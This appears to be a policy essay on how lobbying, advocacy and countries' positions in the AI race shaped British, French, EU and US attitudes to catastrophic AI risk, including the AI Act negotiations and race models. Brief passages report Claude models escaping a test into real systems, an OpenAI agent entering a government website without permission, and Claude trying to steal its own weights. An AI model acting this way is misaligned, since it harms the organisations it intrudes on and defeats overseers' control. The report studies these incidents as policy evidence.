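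If he is right, withholding Mythos achieves less than Anthropic hoped, and anyone may soon be able to download abilities that the company considered too dangerous to release. Mistral presented its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights three weeks later. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) judged it competitive with Chinese open models on several tasks but still below the best American systems. Two days after the launch, Mensch said Mistral was only a few months from catching up and again played down apocalyptic risks (Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

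The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to repair the flaws that closed models find before open models can find them too. Governments could use that time to test powerful models before developers publish the weights, and hold back only those that would seriously help attackers. Developers could still release most models openly. A few companies would still control the most dangerous abilities, which is the kind of concentration of power that worries Mensch. But governments can correct a monopoly later through competition law or public access, whereas they cannot recall published weights.

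### Distant risks distract from present harms

Some people who disagree about regulation agree that warnings of extreme AI risk are a distraction. The Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wants tougher rules for technology companies. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) argued that the focus on existential risk gave those companies access to politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future, while distracting from the harm AI was already doing. Its examples include biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia that falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Mensch, whose company lobbied for weaker rules, called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" in February 2026, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

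Attention to catastrophe could plausibly reduce action on present harms, because ministers and parliaments have limited time, but the evidence is mixed. Britain's institute gave up work on bias as it concentrated on security. In Parliament, however, demands for laws on present harms and on superintelligence arrived within weeks of each other in 2026, and neither seems to have reduced attention to the other.

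The year's incidents also make it hard to call these risks distant. In July, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. In September, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. The damage was far from catastrophic, but governments could respond with measures that also help against present harms. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would cover both an escaped agent and an algorithm that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

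### Seats, meetings and former ministers

Sceptics reach governments through advisory seats, lobbying, former ministers who join companies, government posts and campaign money. Advisory seats, such as LeCun's and Mensch's in France, are good evidence that sceptics have access to governments. They are poor evidence that sceptics influence them, because governments often choose advisers who already agree with them.

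Lobbying is better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials from the start of 2023 to that autumn. Companies and trade associations took part in 84, civil society groups in 12, and academics or research institutes in one. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when the Parliament's negotiators proposed strict duties for systems like ChatGPT.

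These figures measure how much businesses lobbied, not how sceptical they were about catastrophic risk. OpenAI was among the most active lobbyists in the Parliament, with seven meetings, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly warned of extinction. The figures also don't record what was said in the meetings, so they cannot show that a meeting changed a vote.

### The AI Act negotiation of autumn 2023

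The EU's AI Act is a rare case in which lobbying can be traced from the first draft to the final law. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not address foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. The Parliament retreated from that proposal after heavy lobbying. In June 2023, it instead adopted Article 28b, which would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

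Governments then had to agree a common text with the Parliament. By October, negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with the heaviest duties on "very capable foundation models" whose abilities people might not yet fully understand. Developers of these models would have needed regular checks by independent auditors. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, estimated that about ten companies would be in this tier. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the two sides seemed close to a deal on 24 October.

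On 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for the rules for foundation models to be withdrawn. The Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, told the privacy association IAPP that on that day he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10% at most.

Eight days later, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the inherent risks lay in the uses of AI (Rinke, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, which would have left a gap much like the one in Britain's white paper of that March.

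The Commission offered a weaker version of the tiers, and the two sides reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The final Act keeps binding duties for models, but most of the stricter ones apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
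|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, through a code | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above the threshold |
| Risk assessment | Required, including fundamental rights | Left to codes of conduct | Required for systemic risks only |
| Independent experts | Involved in managing risks | No legal requirement | No routine outside audit; the Commission can order an evaluation |
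| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three governments therefore lost on their main demand, since the Act regulates models as well as uses and backs its rules with fines. They did win a narrower scope and a large role for codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Act also exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork if they pose no systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) saw the outcome as a victory for the industry, noting that negotiators had dropped the fundamental-rights checks and that only GPT-4 then met the threshold for systemic risk. Mensch called the final text "perfectly manageable for us".

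It may be less comfortable for Mistral now. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters in use at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ tokens.

That is about 34 trillion tokens, within the range for recent large models. A threshold that exempts a challenger firm one year can apply to it a few years later, once the firm has grown.

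### What Mistral and Cédric O changed

In 2022, his last year as France's digital minister, Cédric O said that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if its rules then differed from America's. In 2023, he became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and ran its relations with the EU when it opened a Brussels office that summer, according to Social Europe. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the EU's AI Act would damage competitiveness and technological sovereignty. O wrote that the rules for foundation models effectively prohibited European language models from emerging.

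Mistral had unusual access for a company of about 20 people. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department barely two months after the company was founded. Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that the state had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before. His remark is the closest thing to direct testimony that founders influenced French policy, though he did not link it to the AI Act and had reason to exaggerate his importance.

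Germany offers a clearer example of a government adopting a position that a company had lobbied for. Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, had 12 meetings with ministers and senior officials between June and November 2023. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. The German government adopted that position, and it became the core of the joint paper. This does not prove that Aleph Alpha was the source, because Microsoft had made the same point to the Commission in March.

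Whether O and Mistral changed France's position can only be inferred. The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government in the Senate, "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position" (PYMNTS). Her accusation does not settle the matter, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also described the three governments as acting under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The timing supports this, since talks had been moving towards a tiered system before the three objected.

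But the French government wanted national AI companies years before Mistral existed, and it might have resisted the rules with little prompting. Italy joined the joint paper without having a developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Lobbying probably gave the French government arguments, technical detail and a sense of urgency for a position it was already inclined to take. Mistral's existence mattered as much as its lobbying, because it gave the government a promising company to protect.

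Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. It also cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. The government still gave him a seat on its AI committee in September 2023, and a ban on lobbying former colleagues does little if they can ask for his advice.

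Mistral's appeal to sovereignty also suffered when it announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024. MLex reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap is documented, but it does not establish that the companies coordinated, and Microsoft invested only €15 million.

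The lobbying continued after the law passed. Companies that had failed to keep models out of the law could still try to weaken the code of practice, which explains how to comply with it. In early 2025, Meta attacked a draft of the code as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

### Government posts and campaign money in America

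Sceptics in the United States have had more direct access to government. Sacks used to work in the White House, and he and Marc Andreessen still advise the president on science. In September 2026, Sacks told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

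These appointments brought people who argue as Mensch and LeCun do into government, but they are weak evidence that such arguments persuaded it. Trump chose Sacks, whose preference for light regulation was already public. The appointments also did not guarantee the policies these people favoured, as the export controls on Anthropic showed.

Andreessen's firm has also spent money on elections. In 2025, it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Not all of its donors are sceptical of catastrophic risk, since OpenAI's chief executive has warned that AI could cause human extinction. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

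Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Europe's AI wake-up call*). He faced several strong rivals, so his defeat does not show that the fund's money decided the race.

The November midterms went worse for the industry. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so industry-backed candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. A large campaign fund can still influence the winners if they avoid the subject for fear of becoming its next target, but election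 results would not show this.

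## Did France lack people to raise the alarm about AI risk?

In mid-2024, *Introduction to French AI Policy* argued that the French government lacked interest in catastrophic risk because "barely anybody has tried presenting the AI Safety side of the debate". Other countries also had sceptics like Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, so scepticism alone could not explain why France worried less than Britain. The difference was that France lacked prominent people raising the alarm. The post suggested that the government was open to persuasion.

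Commenters call the author Lucie, probably Lucie Philippon, whom CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, named as a collaborator later that year. Lucie had been working with the government since January 2024, and admitted to being more sure of the facts than of how to interpret them. The explanation that France lacked advocates could be right, but it is convenient for the people who hold it, because it implies that someone should fund more advocates.

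### Two cases and one difference

The argument is based on the differences between two cases. In the table, "advocates" are people who publicly urge governments to act on catastrophic risk.

| | Prominent sceptics | Prominent advocates | Government attention to catastrophic risk, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Yes | High |
| France | Yes | Very few | Low |

John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. It works only if the cases are alike in every other relevant respect, and Britain and France were not. For example, Britain had left the EU and had a world-leading laboratory in London. Either fact could explain the differences in the table as well as the presence of advocates could.

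The first column also varies more than it appears to. Britain had sceptics, such as Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then a senior executive at Meta, but Sunak chose a critic of the AI race to lead the AI taskforce. The French government put LeCun, Mensch and Cédric O on its advisory committee. Mensch also ran the company on which many French hopes for AI rested, whereas the head of Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, had signed a warning about extinction. France may therefore have had both weaker advocates and stronger sceptics, and two cases cannot show which mattered more. The French government also chose to appoint the best-known opponents of the argument about AI risk, which is different from never having heard it.

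Canada, a third case, suggests that famous advocates cannot guarantee that a government will keep its attention on AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous scientists to raise the alarm, both built their careers there. The government announced an AI safety institute in 2024, but in June 2025 its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada should stop putting so much weight on warnings and regulation.

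### Britain's long head start

British advocates had been organising for nearly two decades before the Bletchley summit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and according to Ritchie and colleagues, its progress helped prompt British concern about catastrophic risk from around 2012. In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race.

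Effective altruism also took shape in Oxford, and its donors paid for much of this research. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and colleagues work, grew out of Bostrom's institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London used similar research to advise officials. When Ian Hogarth needed scientists for the taskforce in 2023, he could bring in Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge.

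Yet for most of those years the government paid little attention to them. In 2016, a Commons committee studying robotics and AI worried mainly about biased systems. In 2018, ministers set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to focus on those two subjects. Nine years passed between *Superintelligence* and the Bletchley summit, so famous advocates were not enough to change British policy.

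The community made more difference once ChatGPT and the developers' own warnings had caught the prime minister's attention. A government that decides to test AI models for dangerous abilities needs people who have thought about how to do it, and it cannot train them in a few months. Britain already had some. Their role was smaller than the hypothesis implies but still important, because without them Sunak might have held a summit and then had nobody to run an institute.

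### About twenty people in France

*Introduction to French AI Policy* put the French AI safety community at about 20 people. It named only one French organisation with a strong focus on reducing AI risk, CeSIA. CeSIA started in March 2024, six months after Élisabeth Borne appointed her committee on generative AI. It grew out of EffiSciences, an association that promotes research on catastrophic risks and other pressing problems. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who now directs CeSIA, had led the AI safety unit at EffiSciences since 2022. He also taught a course on AI safety at the École normale supérieure (ENS), where Anne Bouverot, the committee's co-chair, headed the board.

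There were a few other voices, but none had anything like LeCun's public standing. Rignell had criticised the government's priorities in 2023 for the Institut Montaigne, which the post calls the leading French think tank on AI policy, and later joined CeSIA's board. The Future Society, another think tank, had some influence in Paris but was busier elsewhere. In the comments under the post, a reader working for PauseAI France, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models, said the group was writing a reply to the committee's report.

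Segerie's experience suggests that many French decision-makers had not considered the case for concern. In online comments, Segerie recalled giving introductory talks on AI risk at various institutions to audiences that had never heard of scaffolding, the software that lets a chatbot use tools and act as an agent. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that answers questions will find loss of control hard to imagine. The French committee's report fits this account, since it confused two of the best-known public letters on AI risk. But people can also be ignorant of a warning because they have already decided it is unimportant. British officials may also have known no more about scaffolding in 2023.

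### The dispute over effective altruism in London

The British network drew criticism almost as soon as it gained influence. In September 2023, Politico reported that people linked to effective altruism were shaping Sunak's AI plans. Critics objected that a small group with similar views and the same donors had produced the research on AI risk and was now supplying the government with advisers and staff. The concern was greater because most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Effective altruism was also still recovering from the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors.

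Other critics were more concerned that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say in the Bletchley summit. Just before it began, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak, complaining that large technology companies dominated the event.

The network's defenders reply that concern about AI extends well beyond effective altruism. Hinton and Bengio came to their views after decades of building the technology, and neither owes his reputation to the movement's donors. Few people outside the network had spent years on the problem, so a government that wanted expertise quickly had little choice about where to recruit. Companies also have far more money for lobbying than the advocates do, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had far more meetings with officials in Brussels.

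The critics are right that the network had influence, which its members wanted. It is harder to show that the influence was undue. If the network had controlled the British government, Britain would probably have passed at least one law that slowed AI development, and it passed none. But the complaint about the guest list is fair whatever one thinks of effective altruism, because Sunak could have focused on catastrophic risk and still given trade unions more places.

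The same objection could one day cause trouble in France. CeSIA's listed funders include Longview Philanthropy, which is based in London, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge centre. These donors support AI safety groups in several countries. CeSIA discloses the grants, and an organisation that wants to be independent of AI companies needs other funders. But French AI policy puts great weight on not depending on foreigners, and opponents could easily present CeSIA as a local branch of an Anglo-American movement.

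### What CeSIA achieved

CeSIA tried to do in months some of what British institutions had done over many years. By late 2024, it had eight employees and three freelancers. It held round tables with Mistral, the data protection authority CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the testing laboratory LNE, and advised the government on setting up its national evaluation institute. The consultation report for the Paris summit's organisers cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times. Nearly all of this information comes from CeSIA, which has good reason to present its access favourably, and none of it shows that an official changed a decision.

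CeSIA also tried to reach the public through YouTube. Its staff advised, worked with or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed 3.5 million views in a month. Segerie calculated that this was almost 10% of French people who watch YouTube. That is about right if half the population, or roughly 34 million people, watches YouTube and each view is a different person in France. But some people will have watched twice, and some viewers live in Belgium, Quebec or francophone Africa. Even half that audience would be large for a group of eight people, but viewers who worry after watching a video may not put pressure on a minister.

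Segerie's access has improved since then. According to his curriculum vitae (Segerie 2026), he has spoken twice at the French Senate, once before the AI minister, and has appeared on the television channel TF1 and the radio station France Inter. His largest project is an international appeal for "red lines", meaning uses and abilities of AI that governments should ban. The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and 12 Nobel laureates have signed. Segerie's list of countries that sent officials to a follow-up workshop in New Delhi in February 2026 includes Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark and Canada, but not France.

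Segerie is one of the French scientists who have spoken out, and he has published with Bengio on how rival powers could cooperate on AI safety. But most of the famous names in CeSIA's campaigns have come from abroad. Bengio, who backed an opinion piece by CeSIA and spoke at its symposium before the Paris summit, was born in Paris but made his career in Montreal. Stuart Russell, who spoke at the same event, is a British computer scientist at Berkeley. Some French researchers also work elsewhere, such as Fabien Roger, a CeSIA adviser at Anthropic. On this evidence, France still has no advocate at home whose scientific reputation matches LeCun's.

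The sceptics and the organisers of the 2025 summit also still hold official positions. Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard, who both helped to run that summit, now co-chair the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, the national council on AI and digital policy, according to its members' page, *Trombinoscope*. The other members include François Chollet, an AI researcher who has long doubted that machines could rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, and Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of the start-up Dust. None of the 17 members is known mainly for warning about catastrophe. People in France who give such warnings are invited to speak but are rarely appointed to official bodies. In May 2026, Mensch warned a National Assembly inquiry of job losses and of European rules that he considered too burdensome, as CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* reported.

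### Did the advocacy come first?

CeSIA was at work well before French policy changed, so its advocacy could have been a cause, but the order of events gives that idea little support. By the time of the Paris summit, 11 months after CeSIA's launch, its staff had already briefed several regulators, yet the leaders gave safety only one short paragraph. A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably answer that eight people needed more time. But the hypothesis can't be tested if every failure is explained by a lack of advocates.

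The number of advocates also barely changed while the policy did. Segerie's team at CeSIA had seven people in 2026, one fewer than in late 2024. In May 2026, CeSIA advertised three more posts in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) and claimed to advise decision-makers "at the highest levels" in France. Its access therefore seems to have grown even though its staff did not. Britain's AI Security Institute has at least 14 times as many technical staff as CeSIA has people, so it seems unlikely that France changed course because it had acquired a community like Britain's.

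French ministers had begun to pay more attention to AI safety by the spring. France chaired the G7 in 2026, and CeSIA's May newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, reported that one of France's stated aims for the group's digital work was an international consensus on AI safety. But CeSIA complained in the same issue that policy remained far behind public opinion, noting that France supported the EU's plan to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by almost two years.

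In July, CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to the president of the European Commission, asking her to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two negotiators on the Act, also signed. In that month's newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA compared those rules with the 1,389 pages of safety requirements for large aircraft, and complained that AI developers assess their own models against risk limits they set themselves. By then CeSIA could also cite the hacking of Hugging Face. Segerie had doubted that such warnings would help, writing that "nobody seems to care" after Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights.

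When Macron convened governments and companies that November, he also invited researchers, as Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand. The opening of the Paris Call, published by the Élysée, credits policymakers, researchers and AI companies with the preparatory work. The Call also includes incident reporting and verification, which CeSIA had promoted. British MPs and the leading developers had asked for similar measures, so the overlap is weak evidence of CeSIA's influence. French advocates probably played a modest role by explaining the arguments to some officials in advance, so that those officials needed less persuading when events made the subject urgent.

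### Do advocates go where governments listen?

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with advocates gathering in capitals whose governments are already attentive. CeSIA's history gives this some support. Its founders set it up four months after France had offered to host a summit, and CeSIA cited the coming summit as a reason France was becoming crucial for AI safety. It added that it might look further abroad after the summit. Since then it has done much of its work in Brussels, where officials write and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it is helping the Commission's AI Office evaluate how models manipulate people.

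In Britain, too, the state attracted some of its own advisers. Researchers who would otherwise have gone to California could work at the new institute in London, and voluntary groups had more reason to open an office near a government that responded to them. A 2025 count of British advocates would therefore overstate how many had been there to persuade Sunak.

The reverse explanation, that government interest drew people to the field, fails for the older British centres. Bostrom and the founders of the Cambridge centre settled in university towns years before any minister was interested, and their donors kept funding them through a decade when Parliament talked more about bias. Segerie's course also began in 2022, before ChatGPT and before the Paris summit was planned. These people gathered around universities and laboratories before governments took notice of them.

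France had plenty of mathematicians and AI researchers, but Paris had no community like Oxford's. The difference may be that Britain had philosophers with a long-standing interest in the distant future, rich donors who read English, and a laboratory, DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build artificial general intelligence. DeepMind may matter most, because it gave Britain both people who feared advanced AI and a stake in producing it. If so, the advocates were partly a product of Britain's stronger position in AI, and more advocates in Paris would not by themselves have given French ministers the same reasons to listen.

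## Does a country's position in the AI race explain its attitude to risk?

When the warnings about AI reached British ministers, London already had a world-leading AI laboratory, while France was still trying to create one. This difference suggests an explanation based on national interests, in which a government struggling to catch up has too much to lose from caution, whatever its advisers tell it. That explains fairly well which measures governments adopt, but it explains much less well how seriously they take catastrophic risk, because countries in similar positions have reached very different views.

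### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard mathematical model of the idea that competition makes AI developers careless. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by luck, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

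The outcome also depends on two other quantities. The first, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. So at e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The second, μ, is the upper limit on the teams' capabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less cutting corners matters.

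Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams cut until the gain equals the cost, at

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

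or keep full safety if μ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, while a larger role for skill makes it less likely.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
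|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Racing also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, and by its payoff formula, two bitter rivals who each know their own capability can expect 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 each if both took full precautions.

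A team's position affects the safety level it chooses once it knows something about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter rivals this is x ÷ 2, so a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75 and one with 0.5 chooses 0.25. If every capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Applied to countries, the model therefore predicts little caution from those that trail or lead narrowly, and more from a leader far ahead.

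Some experimental evidence supports the prediction that those who trail take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. This finding is tentative, because the study's preregistered hypotheses failed and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The opponent's last move predicted behaviour more reliably. An unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90%. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race.

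### From laboratories to governments

Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams rather than states. They assumed that there is one winner, that precautions always slow teams down, and that every team knows how much risk each precaution removes. They also left out governments. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one reader suggested adding a regulator, and another thought developers would need some safety for their systems to work at all.

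*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. In the model, this is a case of high enmity, which may describe how some people in Washington and Beijing see each other. It fits London and Paris poorly, because neither government would regard an American success in AI as close to a disaster.

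A government, unlike a laboratory, also has to decide whether to make the laboratories within its reach more careful, and to compare the cost with the risk this would remove. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on reach. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000, so that each country's expected loss is 50. A strict law costs the country 10 and halves the risk from the laboratories it covers. A testing institute costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk from the laboratories it can examine.

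| Measure | Share of world risk within reach | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict law in a country with leading laboratories | 60% | 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Strict law in a country with minor laboratories | 5% | 50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 10 | No |
| Institute that can test the leading laboratories' models | 60% | 50 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3 | 1 | Yes |

With these numbers, a strict law is worthwhile only if it covers at least 40% of the world's risk, which few governments could achieve alone. But a country without leading firms may still want an institute, because it can test foreign models if their developers agree.

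The example favours strict laws by ignoring how rivals react. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When one of them slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. A leading country that acted alone might likewise avoid much less than 15.

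Cooperation can also make the law worthwhile for smaller countries. If twelve countries with 5% of the risk each passed it together, each would avoid a loss of 15 at a cost of 10. This may be why the French committee on generative AI proposed a world organisation with binding standards while the French government opposed binding rules for models in Europe, and why Andy Burnham wants a G20 agreement before a British law. However, a voluntary agreement would leave each country with an incentive to stay out, since it would avoid a loss of 13.75 at no cost if the other eleven still passed the law.

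The results also depend on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. For a government that can influence only 5% of the risk, the strict law would be worth passing if ministers put the chance of catastrophe above 40%. Below about 1.7%, even the institute would be a waste of money. Two governments in the same position can therefore choose differently because they disagree about the danger, and the example doesn't explain why they disagree.

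### France as a challenger

A country's position in the AI race affects both how much it gives up by passing a strict AI law and how much risk the law removes. A country with no AI developers gives up little by restricting them, though it may lose access to some foreign models. The leading country gives up a great deal but removes a large part of the risk. A country with a challenger firm faces the worst trade-off, because a strict law would hold back its one contender and leave most of the risk in place.

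This was France's position. In 2024, it ranked third in the world for notable AI models, behind the United States and China, in a Stanford index that Pouget cites. But in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral had not trained a frontier model by July 2026, which they defined as one trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a Californian law. A strict French law on frontier developers with that threshold would have covered no French company, and one with a lower threshold would have mainly affected Mistral.

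Concern about technological sovereignty made such a law look even less attractive. In the race model, this concern would count as mild enmity, because France loses something when an American company wins, even if the product is safe and useful. Pouget traces it to a Gaullist tradition, named after President Charles de Gaulle, and to Macron's wish for a European "third way" between the United States and China. French governments had promoted open-source software as a basis for independence for at least a decade before Mistral had a model to publish, so Mistral's lobbying does not fully explain their preference for open source.

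The French committee linked this concern to computing power. In its 2024 report, it compared the 400,000 graphics processors that four American companies bought in 2023 with the few thousand that European companies bought. The committee argued that France did not need to produce all its own computing power, any more than all its own electricity, but that having to import 80% would be dangerous. It also noted that computing power is easy to detect, measure and prohibit. Restricting it is therefore an attractive way to control dangerous AI, but a country that rents its computing power from abroad could lose access to it.

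This dependence helps explain why the committee, by Pouget's account, saw the American rule on reporting foreign training runs as a tool of domination. The committee also objected to thresholds based on computing power because a developer could avoid them by training a model in pieces, or cross them just by refining a model for a narrower purpose.

The French suspicion was partly reasonable, since the US government would learn about French training runs on American machines while the French government would learn nothing about American runs. But the rule only required reporting and did not stop anyone from training a model. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 are better evidence for the French view.

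The pursuit of sovereignty can also be a reason for caution, because a state that wants to be independent has a reason to test models itself. The committee argued that France could not use AI with confidence in defence, energy or research without knowing how models were trained and what their weaknesses were. This helps explain how France could oppose strict rules for developers and still set up INESIA.

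In 2023, Rignell proposed a different strategy for a country in this position. He thought France had little chance of catching up with the leading American companies, and he called its spending plan largely defensive. He argued that France could instead lead the world in AI safety, drawing on its experience with aircraft and nuclear power and on the more than €100 million it had already put into trustworthy AI research. Carefully chosen European safety requirements would then put less reliable foreign systems at a disadvantage. This strategy is also industrial policy, and it might have suited France better. Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA* (2026) called the €655 million that the French government promised in June derisory compared with the hundreds of billions that Americans were spending.

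France's position in the race therefore made a strict national law unattractive, but it did not force ministers to play down the risks. They chose to bet on catching up, and warnings of catastrophe were inconvenient for that strategy. France's position also cannot explain the Paris Call of November 2026, because the country still had one challenger firm and still trailed the United States.

A challenger such as Mistral that publishes its models' weights does little to slow the leaders while they keep theirs secret. In Gan's model, if all laboratories publish every advance immediately, none can get ahead, so they slow to the safer pace they would choose together. But Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and also reaches foreign rivals.

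### Britain's laboratory and its ally

Britain's position is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London and its parent company in California. Schwab and colleagues go by a developer's headquarters, so they count Britain as a country without a frontier developer. A British law could bind researchers in London, but Google could move some of their work abroad, and the law would not cover what OpenAI or Anthropic does in San Francisco. In the invented example, Britain could reach more than 5% of the risk but probably well under the 40% needed to justify a strict law.

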